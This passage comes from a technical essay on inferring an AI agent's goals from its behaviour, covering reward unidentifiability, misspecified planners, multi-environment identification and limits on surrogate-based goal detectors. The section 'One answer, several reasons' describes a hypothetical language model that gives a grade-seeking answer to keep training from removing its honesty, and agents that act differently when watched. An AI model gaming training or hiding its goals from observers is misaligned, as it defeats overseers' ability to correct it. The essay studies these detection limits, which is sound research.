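| Fixed habit, zero reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greedy, rewarded for its usual button | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the agent presses 2 in L after the swap, the habit and greedy explanations fail as they stand. The anti-rational explanation fits the result of this test and every other, because a planner receives a description of the environment $w$ as well as a reward function, and $-p(w, -R) = p(w, R)$ for every $w$. Shah and colleagues likewise conclude that even if an optimal agent plans the same way across many tasks, its behaviour also fits an agent that minimises the opposite reward.

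The habit explanation fails only if the observer assumes that the habit can't depend on the wiring. Otherwise, the observer could keep the explanation by adding a rule for the new wiring, because Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can be any function. Each new environment would need another rule, which the observer could take from the record of what the agent did there.

The rational and anti-rational pairs make identical predictions about the agent, but the choice between them matters once someone separates the reward function from its planner. A helper that maximised $-R$ would do the agent the greatest possible harm, and a detector that reported only the reward function would return "wants to avoid R" for an agent that always pursues R.

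### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

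This reply rules out the anti-rational pair by assuming that the agent does better than chance by its own reward function. Any conclusion about the agent's objectives then depends partly on that assumption, which a good fit to the agent's behaviour does not test. Training does not justify the assumption for an AI agent, even though it favours success, because it selects a policy by what the policy does, and both pairs have the same policy. The assumption looks more like a convention about what we mean by wanting something.

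Milder departures from rationality, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, are different because they can change what an agent does in new situations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate mention two ways to allow for them. Researchers can add detail to the assumed planner by hand or try to learn the planner from data.

A bias can even make rewards easier to infer, if researchers know what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns where it is. An observer who wrongly assumed that this person was rational would draw the wrong conclusion from the same move.

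Shah and colleagues tested the other approach, learning the planner, on simulated agents. The agents moved around gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds:

- an optimal agent;
- two that overvalued immediate rewards, one of which foresaw its own temptation and planned around it;
- one that looked only a few steps ahead;
- one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one that was underconfident.

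Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The researchers' planner was a neural network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm.

In one method, they trained this network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then kept it fixed while they searched for the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. In another, they knew none of the rewards. They first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. To score a method, they planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the achievable true reward this earned. They also tested how well the fitted planner and rewards predicted the agent's actions after the walls had moved. The averages over the twelve agents are:

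| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67% | 59% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Fit planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 61% |
| Fit planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 69% |

Prediction rates are low for all the methods, partly because several actions are often equally good. Fitting both parts without the optimal start predicted actions best for all twelve agents but recovered almost none of the reward, so an observer who chose a method by predictive accuracy would have picked the one worst at recovering reward. That method earned the same 2.6% for each agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the agents and that the network had encoded their behaviour in the planner. This solution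 is close to the fixed habit with zero reward, and ordinary training produced it without being designed to.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped, but less than the network's imprecision hurt. Their figures support this for the six agents without noise, whose behaviour nearly matched the assumptions of an exact planning algorithm. When they replaced the network with that algorithm, the inferred rewards scored 96% on average for these agents, compared with 87% for the planner learned from known rewards. The algorithm's assumptions fitted the six noisy agents poorly, and its average for them was only 48%, compared with 92% for the learned planner.

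To apply a method that relies on known rewards to an unfamiliar AI agent, an observer would need other agents with known goals and would have to assume that the unfamiliar agent plans as they do. Learned goal recognisers for biased agents depend on a similar assumption.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

If the observer's planner is only slightly wrong, one might hope that the inferred reward function is only slightly wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that nothing guarantees this. The agent's policy comes from one behavioural model, $g$, and the observer assumes another, $f$. The observer therefore ends up with a reward function $R_h$ for which

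$$f(R_h) = g(R^\star),$$

where $R^\star$ is the true one. To measure the error, Skalse and Abate use a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scaling. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

An error in the temperature does no harm by this measure because it only rescales the rewards, but an error in the discount can do a lot of harm. Even if that error is tiny, an observer who allows all reward functions has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5 to the true reward function.

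For example, suppose an agent can travel from A to C either directly, for a reward of 1, or through B, for no reward. We then subtract 180 from the reward for the step from A to B and add 200 to the reward for the step from B to C. If the agent's discount factor is 0.90, a reward of 200 one step later is worth 180, so the changes cancel and the agent still goes directly to C. An observer who takes the discount factor to be 0.91 values the later reward at 182, calculates that the route through B is worth 2, and expects the agent to take it. When the agent goes directly to C, the observer rejects the agent's true reward function and accepts one that ranks the two routes the other way round.

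This is a worst case, and it requires rewards of about 200 to reverse a difference of 1. With rewards between −1 and 1, the same mistake about the discount would shift the comparison by only about 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among them. This is another assumption that we can't confirm from the agent's behaviour.

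Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy, which any surrogate will have. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses once between two options, the first better by 0.01. It picks the first with probability 0.5025. If the first were worse by 0.01, the probability would be 0.4975, so a copying error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Excluding reward functions with such small numbers would not solve this, because potential shaping can make the numbers as large as we like without changing the choices. The problem is worst when the agent is almost indifferent. An error of that size would not reverse the preference if the agent chose one option nine times in ten.

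Errors about the dynamics are as serious as errors about the discount. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to end up to the right, above right or below right. One reward function could give 1 for each of these three moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, one favours going right and the other favours going left. An observer who does not know that the floor is slippery may infer either. The observer needs to know how slippery the agent thinks the floor is, even if the agent is wrong, because the agent plans with its own beliefs.

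### Rational choices based on unknown beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational under both. An observer can infer her goal from the call only if they know what she believes about Bob's hand.

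*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences. Both groups assume that people choose rationally, given their beliefs about how their actions affect what happens next. An observer who uses the true dynamics in place of those beliefs also assumes that the beliefs are correct.

Even unlimited observation of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers an observer who knows which actions are optimal for every possible reward function on states and actions, which is far more than any real observer knows. The observer wants to recover the transition probabilities behind those actions. For an agent with $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, these probabilities have $mn(n-1)$ free parameters. If none of the probabilities is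 zero, a family of alternatives with $n(n-1)$ free parameters gives exactly the same optimal actions. With ten states and four actions, 90 of the 360 parameters remain undetermined.

Rewards that also depend on the next state usually determine the probabilities completely, because such a reward can apply to just one outcome of an action. But an actual agent has only one reward function, and the observer doesn't know it.

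### What behaviour can still exclude

Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can conclude about a rational agent's next decision when its beliefs are partly unknown. They represent the beliefs by a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable. They call an agent grounded in an environment if, for every decision, its model assigns the right probabilities to everything the observer can measure there. A grounded agent can still be wrong about the effects of an outside intervention, because many causal models fit the same measurements.

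They then define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one decision is worse than some alternative under every causal model that fits the data. The observer can then be sure that the agent won't take it. An agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one in this way.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. Let $Y$ be the agent's measured success, between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, where the agent receives no other information before deciding, the observer can exclude decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

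$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;-\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big) > 0.$$

The first term is the worst case for $d$. It counts the successes among cases in which $Z$ already had the value $z$, as if every other case would fail. The term in brackets is the best case for $d^*$, in which every other case would succeed. The observer can exclude $d^*$ only when the worst case for $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$.

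In the medical example, a second drug fixes a patient's blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients already had. The AI knows how those patients respond to treatments 0 and 1. The data show how the other 60% respond at their own blood pressure, but not how they would respond at the new level.

| Treatment | Successes known at this level | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 of all patients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
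| 1 | 0.4 of all patients | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. The worst case for treatment 0 minus the best case for treatment 1 is $0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$. Both differences are negative, so the observer can exclude neither treatment. The two internal models that favour opposite treatments lie within the ranges between these worst and best cases. One gives success rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, and the other gives 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1.

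The observer does learn that the AI can't believe treatment 0 is better by more than 0.4, or treatment 1 by more than 0.8. To exclude a treatment, the observer would need an intervention that changes fewer patients' blood pressure. Let $q$ be the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure. The theorem implies that the observer can exclude the less successful treatment only if the gap between the two success rates among those patients is greater than $(1-q)/q$. When $q$ is 0.9, a gap of 0.12 is enough. When $q$ is 0.4, the gap would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible, so no treatment results could have made this AI predictable. The observer can exclude a treatment in this way only if more than half of the patients were already at the new level.

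Bellot and colleagues also work out what follows from weaker assumptions. The numbers below are lower limits on how much better the AI can believe one treatment is than the other, and a limit of −1 means that the data provide no information.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, blood pressure fixed | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
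| The AI has its own measure of success, which is at least 90% likely to be positive when the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure works differently in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

The case in which the AI has its own measure of success is the closest to inferring goals, because in the other cases the observer already knows what the AI is trying to achieve and can measure it. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's own measure relates to the official one, both limits fall to −1 and the observer cannot rule anything out from the AI's behaviour.

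Even with grounding, some claims about an agent's intentions can't be inferred from its behaviour. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour of a grounded agent is consistent with the agent believing that its decisions are fair in this sense. A detector that uses only behaviour therefore can't establish that an agent means to be unfair.

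### One answer, several reasons

Beliefs about training could affect an agent's behaviour in the same way as a different goal. Suppose a language model in training believes one answer is right but expects a better grade for a second. In its written reasoning, it considers that giving the second answer would keep training from removing its honesty. It seems to dismiss this thought but still gives the second answer.

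A model that cared only about its grade would give the same answer, and so would one that had come to believe the expected answer. These models could behave differently after training. One that had been protecting its honesty would go back to the answer it believed. An observer could learn more from the written reasoning than from the answer, but still could not be sure why the model gave it, because the model in the example seems to reject the reason that would explain its choice. More generally, an agent that knows someone is watching may act as an agent with a different goal would. A surrogate trained only on the answers would learn the same behaviour in all these cases.

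## How watching the agent in several environments narrows the candidates

In the two-room example, two reward functions that had fitted equally well led to very different predictions about a jammed door, so an observer who watched the agent there could discard one of them. This inference assumes that the agent knows how the environment has changed, plans again, and still has the same reward function.

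### Why two environments can be enough

Suppose a maximum-causal-entropy agent acts in two environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics. Its policy in each environment gives the reward function up to one unknown value per state. The reward function is the same in both, so the two expressions for it must agree:

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(S') \mid s,a] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(S') \mid s,a].$$

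The subscripts mark the environment. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ of these equations and $2n$ unknown values. One unknown always stays free, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues prove that if the dynamics differ enough to fix all the other unknowns, the two policies determine the reward function up to that constant.

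Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank is the number of independent columns, which here is the number of unknown values the equations can determine. The condition involves only the dynamics, so an observer can check it before watching the agent.

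A working door and a jammed one pass this test. When the door is jammed, the agent's choices in L show how much it prefers one action to the other, apart from where the actions lead. When the door works, any further preference for moving must come from a difference in value between the rooms.

The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues found that it held in all 100 of their trials with random dynamics, 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square (20% or 40% of the time). Changing the agent's discount factor while keeping the grid's dynamics fixed met the condition too.

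These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, there are $n^2k$ rewards to determine. Two policies supply only $2n(k-1)$ numbers, so two environments can never be enough.

An observer can't identify some features of a reward function, however many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, which is one the agent can't influence, such as the weather. An agent that likes sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't care, because neither can change the weather. The difference would matter only if the agent gained some influence over the variable.

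### Choosing the environments

The idea of choosing environments in order to learn a reward function goes back to Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an optimal agent that never randomises and whose rewards depend only on the state it reaches. Their observer can set the dynamics at will, and uses this power as follows:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state.
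2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The $\alpha$ at which the agent changes its mind gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

The observer can test all the states at once, repeatedly halving the range of possible values for each $\alpha$. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The observer can never learn the units of the reward or a constant added to it from the agent's choices, but Amin and Singh regard these as matters of representation because neither affects behaviour in any environment.

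Few observers have this much control. In a more realistic example, the observer can only move the walls of a maze. The agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing through a square y. It may want only x, or it may also like y a little. When the observer rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y and roughly how much. Amin and Singh also tried to recover rewards from single mazes of 100 squares, in which the best square was worth 10. Even their best attempt misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

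*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the machine makes a mistake, meaning that its behaviour falls short by more than $\epsilon$. If someone else picks the tasks, the machine may never identify the person's reward function, since the tasks may all be alike. But it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, however many tasks there are, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards.

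### When two explanations nearly fit

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. When the policies are estimated from data, the condition can be badly misleading. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, their only effect is that one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $\beta'$. The pair passes the rank test for any $\beta'$ above zero. Yet the opposite reward function, which penalises state 1, fits the agent's behaviour almost as well, and a policy optimised for it does badly in a third environment where the agent's actions matter.

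The evidence is weak. With $\beta' = 0.01$, a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, an agent that wants to be in state 1 chooses the action in question about 49.8% of the time, compared with about 50.2% for an agent that wants to avoid state 1. An observer would need more than 100,000 visits to state 0 to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace exact identification with a weaker aim. They call a fitted reward function $\hat r$ $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for every $P$ in the set,

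$$V_P^{\star}(r) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is the true reward function, $V_P^\star(r)$ is the best achievable return under $P$, and $\pi_P(\hat r)$ is the policy that is optimal for $\hat r$. In words, anyone who plans with the fitted reward function loses at most $\varepsilon$ by the agent's own standards.

Whether a reward function transfers depends on the geometry of what each environment leaves open. If we think of a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each state and action, the changes that make no difference to behaviour in one environment form a flat subspace. The directions at right angles to it make up the identifiable subspace, which is the part of the reward function that behaviour in that environment can reveal. Two environments always share one hidden direction, the added constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how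 far apart their other hidden directions are by an angle $\theta$, technically the second principal angle. If the agent's behaviour in both environments is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the fitted reward function, the loss under any dynamics is at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

In the example with two states, $\theta$ is close to zero, so the bound allows a large loss.

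The constant $C$ can be very large. For a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, one of its factors is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments were more encouraging about the role of the angle. The researchers recovered rewards from two agents in a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind.

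### Looking where there is most left to learn

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments an observer should choose from a fixed list when each demonstration is hard to obtain. Their method has a warm-up phase and an active phase.

In the warm-up, the observer goes through the list in order and fits a reward function to all the demonstrations so far. This phase is necessary because how informative an environment is depends on the reward function, so the observer can't tell which ones are informative until its estimate is roughly right.

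In the active phase, the observer computes a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ for each environment $P$. It measures how strongly the agent's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward function in each direction. A direction with no response lies outside the identifiable subspace. The sum of these matrices over all rounds so far, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}$, shows what the observer has already learned. The next environment is the one with the largest information gain,

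$$\big\|\mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}^{-1/2}\;\mathcal{H}_P\;\mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

with the inverse taken within the identifiable subspace of the whole list. The gain is large when $P$ would reveal a lot about directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The same quantity limits how badly the current estimate can do in $P$, so the observer goes next to the environment where the guarantee is weakest.

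After $N$ demonstrations, the worst loss over the list is of order $1/N$, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and each round has a limited number of demonstrations. The bound grows with the dimension of the identifiable subspace but not with the length of the list, so redundant environments don't increase it after the warm-up. For an environment that isn't on the list, any directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals add an error that more demonstrations don't reduce.

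The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent is optimal apart from noise of a known temperature. In the experiments every state and action had its own feature, so the first assumption excluded no possible reward, but in a larger system the observer would have to choose the features. Villin and colleagues show that a nearly optimal agent adds an error that no amount of data removes. Misjudging the temperature adds a similar error, which grows with the square of the mistake. The theory does not cover an agent that never randomises.

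The researchers tested the method on simulated agents with 20 states and 5 actions, using lists of ten environments. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows these losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | List with evenly spread differences | List with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
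| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly spread list, using several environments instead of one made the biggest difference, and choosing them cleverly added little. Choosing cleverly mattered more on the uneven list, where some environments were nearly redundant and others gave information that the rest did not.

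The largest saving came in a test with 100 small mazes, where active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. But this version of active choice had no warm-up, and the theory doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward function, so the researchers set it to a third of the budget, which seems to have been longer than necessary.

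A maze can be a good test of what an agent wants even if the agent can't reach any of its goals there. The method often chose such mazes. The simulated agent wandered at random in them, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

### Asking the agent and asking the copy

In all these studies, the new evidence comes from the original agent acting in the new environment. Running the surrogate there instead cannot narrow the candidates, because the surrogate was fitted to recordings that are consistent with all of them. It will do the same thing in the second environment whichever candidate is true.

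The mistake can even produce a precise answer. Take a clone that sees only the state, so that its policy $\pi$ is the same in both environments. If the observer treats its behaviour in the second environment as the agent's, the logarithms in the equation for two environments cancel and leave

$$V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(S') \mid s,a] = V_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(S') \mid s,a].$$

When the rank condition holds, the only solutions are constants, so the reward function is the log-policy reward, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$, plus a constant. The observer would appear to have identified the agent's goal, and would conclude that the agent wants only to take its usual actions. Because of how the clone works, the observer would reach the same conclusion about any agent.

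A clone with richer inputs, such as an image of the whole maze, may behave differently in the new environment. As in CoinRun, though, the change shows only how the clone extrapolates.

Fitting a reward function to the clone doesn't help either when all the data come from one environment. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, IRL with demonstrations from one environment did slightly worse in new environments than behavioural cloning did. The usual argument for IRL is that a reward function transfers where a policy doesn't, but in these experiments IRL had that advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

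A surrogate, or a set of reward functions fitted to it, can still help the observer decide where to test the agent. The best environment is one where the remaining candidates predict different behaviour. Villin and colleagues also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance, from their dynamics alone, which would suit an observer who gets only one session with the agent. With the best selection rule they compared, this version's worst loss on new environments was 12.64 for the uneven list, compared with 12.40 when the observer could adapt along the way.

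Even the original agent may not satisfy the assumptions. A trained network with fixed weights may keep following its old policy when the dynamics change, instead of planning again. The equations would then return the log-policy reward for the agent itself. This could mean that the agent has only habits, or that it has a distant goal and hasn't detected the change. The observer would need to give the agent time or some other means to learn the new dynamics before inferring a preference from its behaviour. Even then, no choice of environment can distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward function.

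### What old logs can still show

An observer who can no longer run the agent may still have recordings made while its environment was changing. Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent in a changing environment provides the same kind of evidence as several agents in different environments, as long as it adapts to the changes and its reward function stays the same. For example, a delivery robot's logs might cover both dry and icy roads. The observer can split the logs by road surface, estimate the dynamics in each part and check the rank condition. However, if the operator retrained the robot between the two seasons, its goals may also have changed.

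Small errors in the estimated dynamics can make a matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to leaving another unknown free. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, this value must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the estimated dynamics.

Deadlines are another source of variation. Cao and colleagues study tasks of fixed length in which the reward function doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. At the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and that known final value. Earlier choices also depend on the rewards it expects later. Under certain conditions on the dynamics, comparing early and late choices determines the reward function up to a constant, even in a single environment. The agent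 must know how much time is left, and the clone must take the step number as an input. Otherwise the clone would average early and late choices together, hiding the difference between them.

The observer can also ask a narrower question: whether the recorded behaviour is enough to predict what the agent would do in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether every reward function that fits two recorded environments leads to the optimal policy in a given third one. The third environment passes if watching the agent there would reveal nothing new about its reward function. In their model of a company deciding how much to invest, productivity was exogenous, and the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full identification. Even so, logs from two levels of economic uncertainty were enough to predict the company's policy at a much higher level of uncertainty.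 The test needs only the dynamics of the three environments, so an observer with old logs can use it to learn which predictions they support and which would require observing the agent again.

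## What a fitted copy inherits from the agent

An observer who has only old logs might train a surrogate on them and examine it to learn more about the agent's goal, but information theory limits how much the surrogate can reveal. Experiments on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, show what the student inherits in practice. The teacher corresponds to the agent and the student to the surrogate.

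### No more about the goal than the record holds

Write $G$ for the agent's goal, $D$ for the recorded trajectories and $S$ for the surrogate. Normally these form a chain, $G \to D \to S$: the goal influences the record, the record influences the surrogate, and the goal has no other route to the surrogate. The mutual information $I(G;D)$ measures, in bits, how much the record reduces uncertainty about the goal on average. For any such chain, the data processing inequality states that

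$$I(G;S) \le I(G;D).$$

The proof counts the information that the record and the surrogate give together in two ways:

$$I(G;D) + I(G;S \mid D) = I(G;S) + I(G;D \mid S).$$

The term $I(G;S \mid D)$ is the information about the agent's goal $G$ that the surrogate $S$ adds for someone who already has the record of behaviour $D$. It is zero when the three form a Markov chain $G \to D \to S$, meaning that the surrogate depends on the goal only through the record. Then $I(G;D) = I(G;S) + I(G;D \mid S)$, and because the last term can't be negative, $I(G;S)$ can't exceed $I(G;D)$. This still holds if the surrogate also depends on random seeds, its architecture or earlier training, provided these have no connection with this particular agent. A detector that uses only the surrogate adds one more link to the chain, so its verdict can't hold more information about the goal than the surrogate does.

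Suppose an observer in CoinRun initially thinks it equally likely that the agent's goal is to get the coin or to go right, which is one bit of uncertainty. Recordings from the original levels look the same in both cases, so they carry zero bits about the goal, and so does any surrogate trained on them. Suppose the observer then adds one recording from a level with the coin moved, where a coin-seeker would collect it with probability 0.9 and an agent heading right with probability 0.5. That recording carries about 0.15 bits, and training a thousand surrogates on it would not raise that figure. We saw earlier that copying preserves reward ambiguity when two reward functions produce the same behaviour. The inequality extends this to evidence that favours one goal without proving it is the agent's.

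A detector can still be correct without learning anything about the particular agent. If most agents trained on these levels head right, a detector that always returned "heads right" would usually be correct without using any recordings. A pretrained surrogate can supply this kind of general knowledge. To find out whether a detector learns about the particular agent, researchers have to test it on agents with different goals.

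### Easier to read, but no richer

Mutual information assumes an observer who can carry out any computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages contain the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use:

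$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss with which any rule in the family predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $\varnothing$ means predicting without $X$. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much $X$ lowers that loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing the data can increase $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, as decrypting a message does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful reading, in which processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable.

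For example, suppose an observer records many agents at a junction with food on one side. Half always go towards the food and half always go away from it. Each recording lists the side with the food and the side the agent chose. Together, these two entries contain one bit about the agent's goal, but neither entry reveals it alone and no weighted sum of the two does either, so a linear classifier performs at chance. A surrogate trained to predict each agent's next turn from its previous one would probably develop an activation that is high when the two entries match. The same linear classifier can identify the goal perfectly from that activation.

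This is a good reason to study a surrogate instead of raw logs. Measuring the benefit requires agents with known goals, and more flexible detectors need more of them. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound with one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and another that grows with the flexibility of the predictive family.

A surrogate may also contain structure that the agent lacks. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, and shapes emerge that travel and collide. A learner with unlimited computing power could simulate the rule. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a limited learner does better to represent the kinds of shapes and how they behave, and so can learn more structure than the generating process contains. Similarly, a surrogate might predict a simple rule-following agent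 by representing a destination, and a detector might then find that destination in the surrogate even though nothing inside the agent represents it.

### Copying actions

The least demanding kind of likeness is that the surrogate acts as the agent did in the recorded states. Even small errors there can matter once the surrogate runs by itself. Suppose it departs from the agent's path once in a thousand steps and never finds its way back. In runs of 100 steps it spends about 5% of its time off the path, but in runs of 1,000 steps it spends about 37%. The classic worst-case bound, as Foster and colleagues present it, is

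$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,H\,L,$$

where $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi^\star$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $H$ is the number of steps and $L$ is the copy's error rate on states the agent visits. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with logarithmic loss often does much better. If the agent never randomises and follows the same rule at every step, the shortfall is at most of order $R \log|\Pi| / n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of trajectories. The number of steps matters only through $R$. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the copies did not fall further behind as the runs got longer. The guarantee requires the agent's true policy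 to be among the candidates, and it may not be if the log omits something the agent could see. When agents randomise and every step can earn a reward, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the agent was recorded, so it would not apply if an observer moved the coin.

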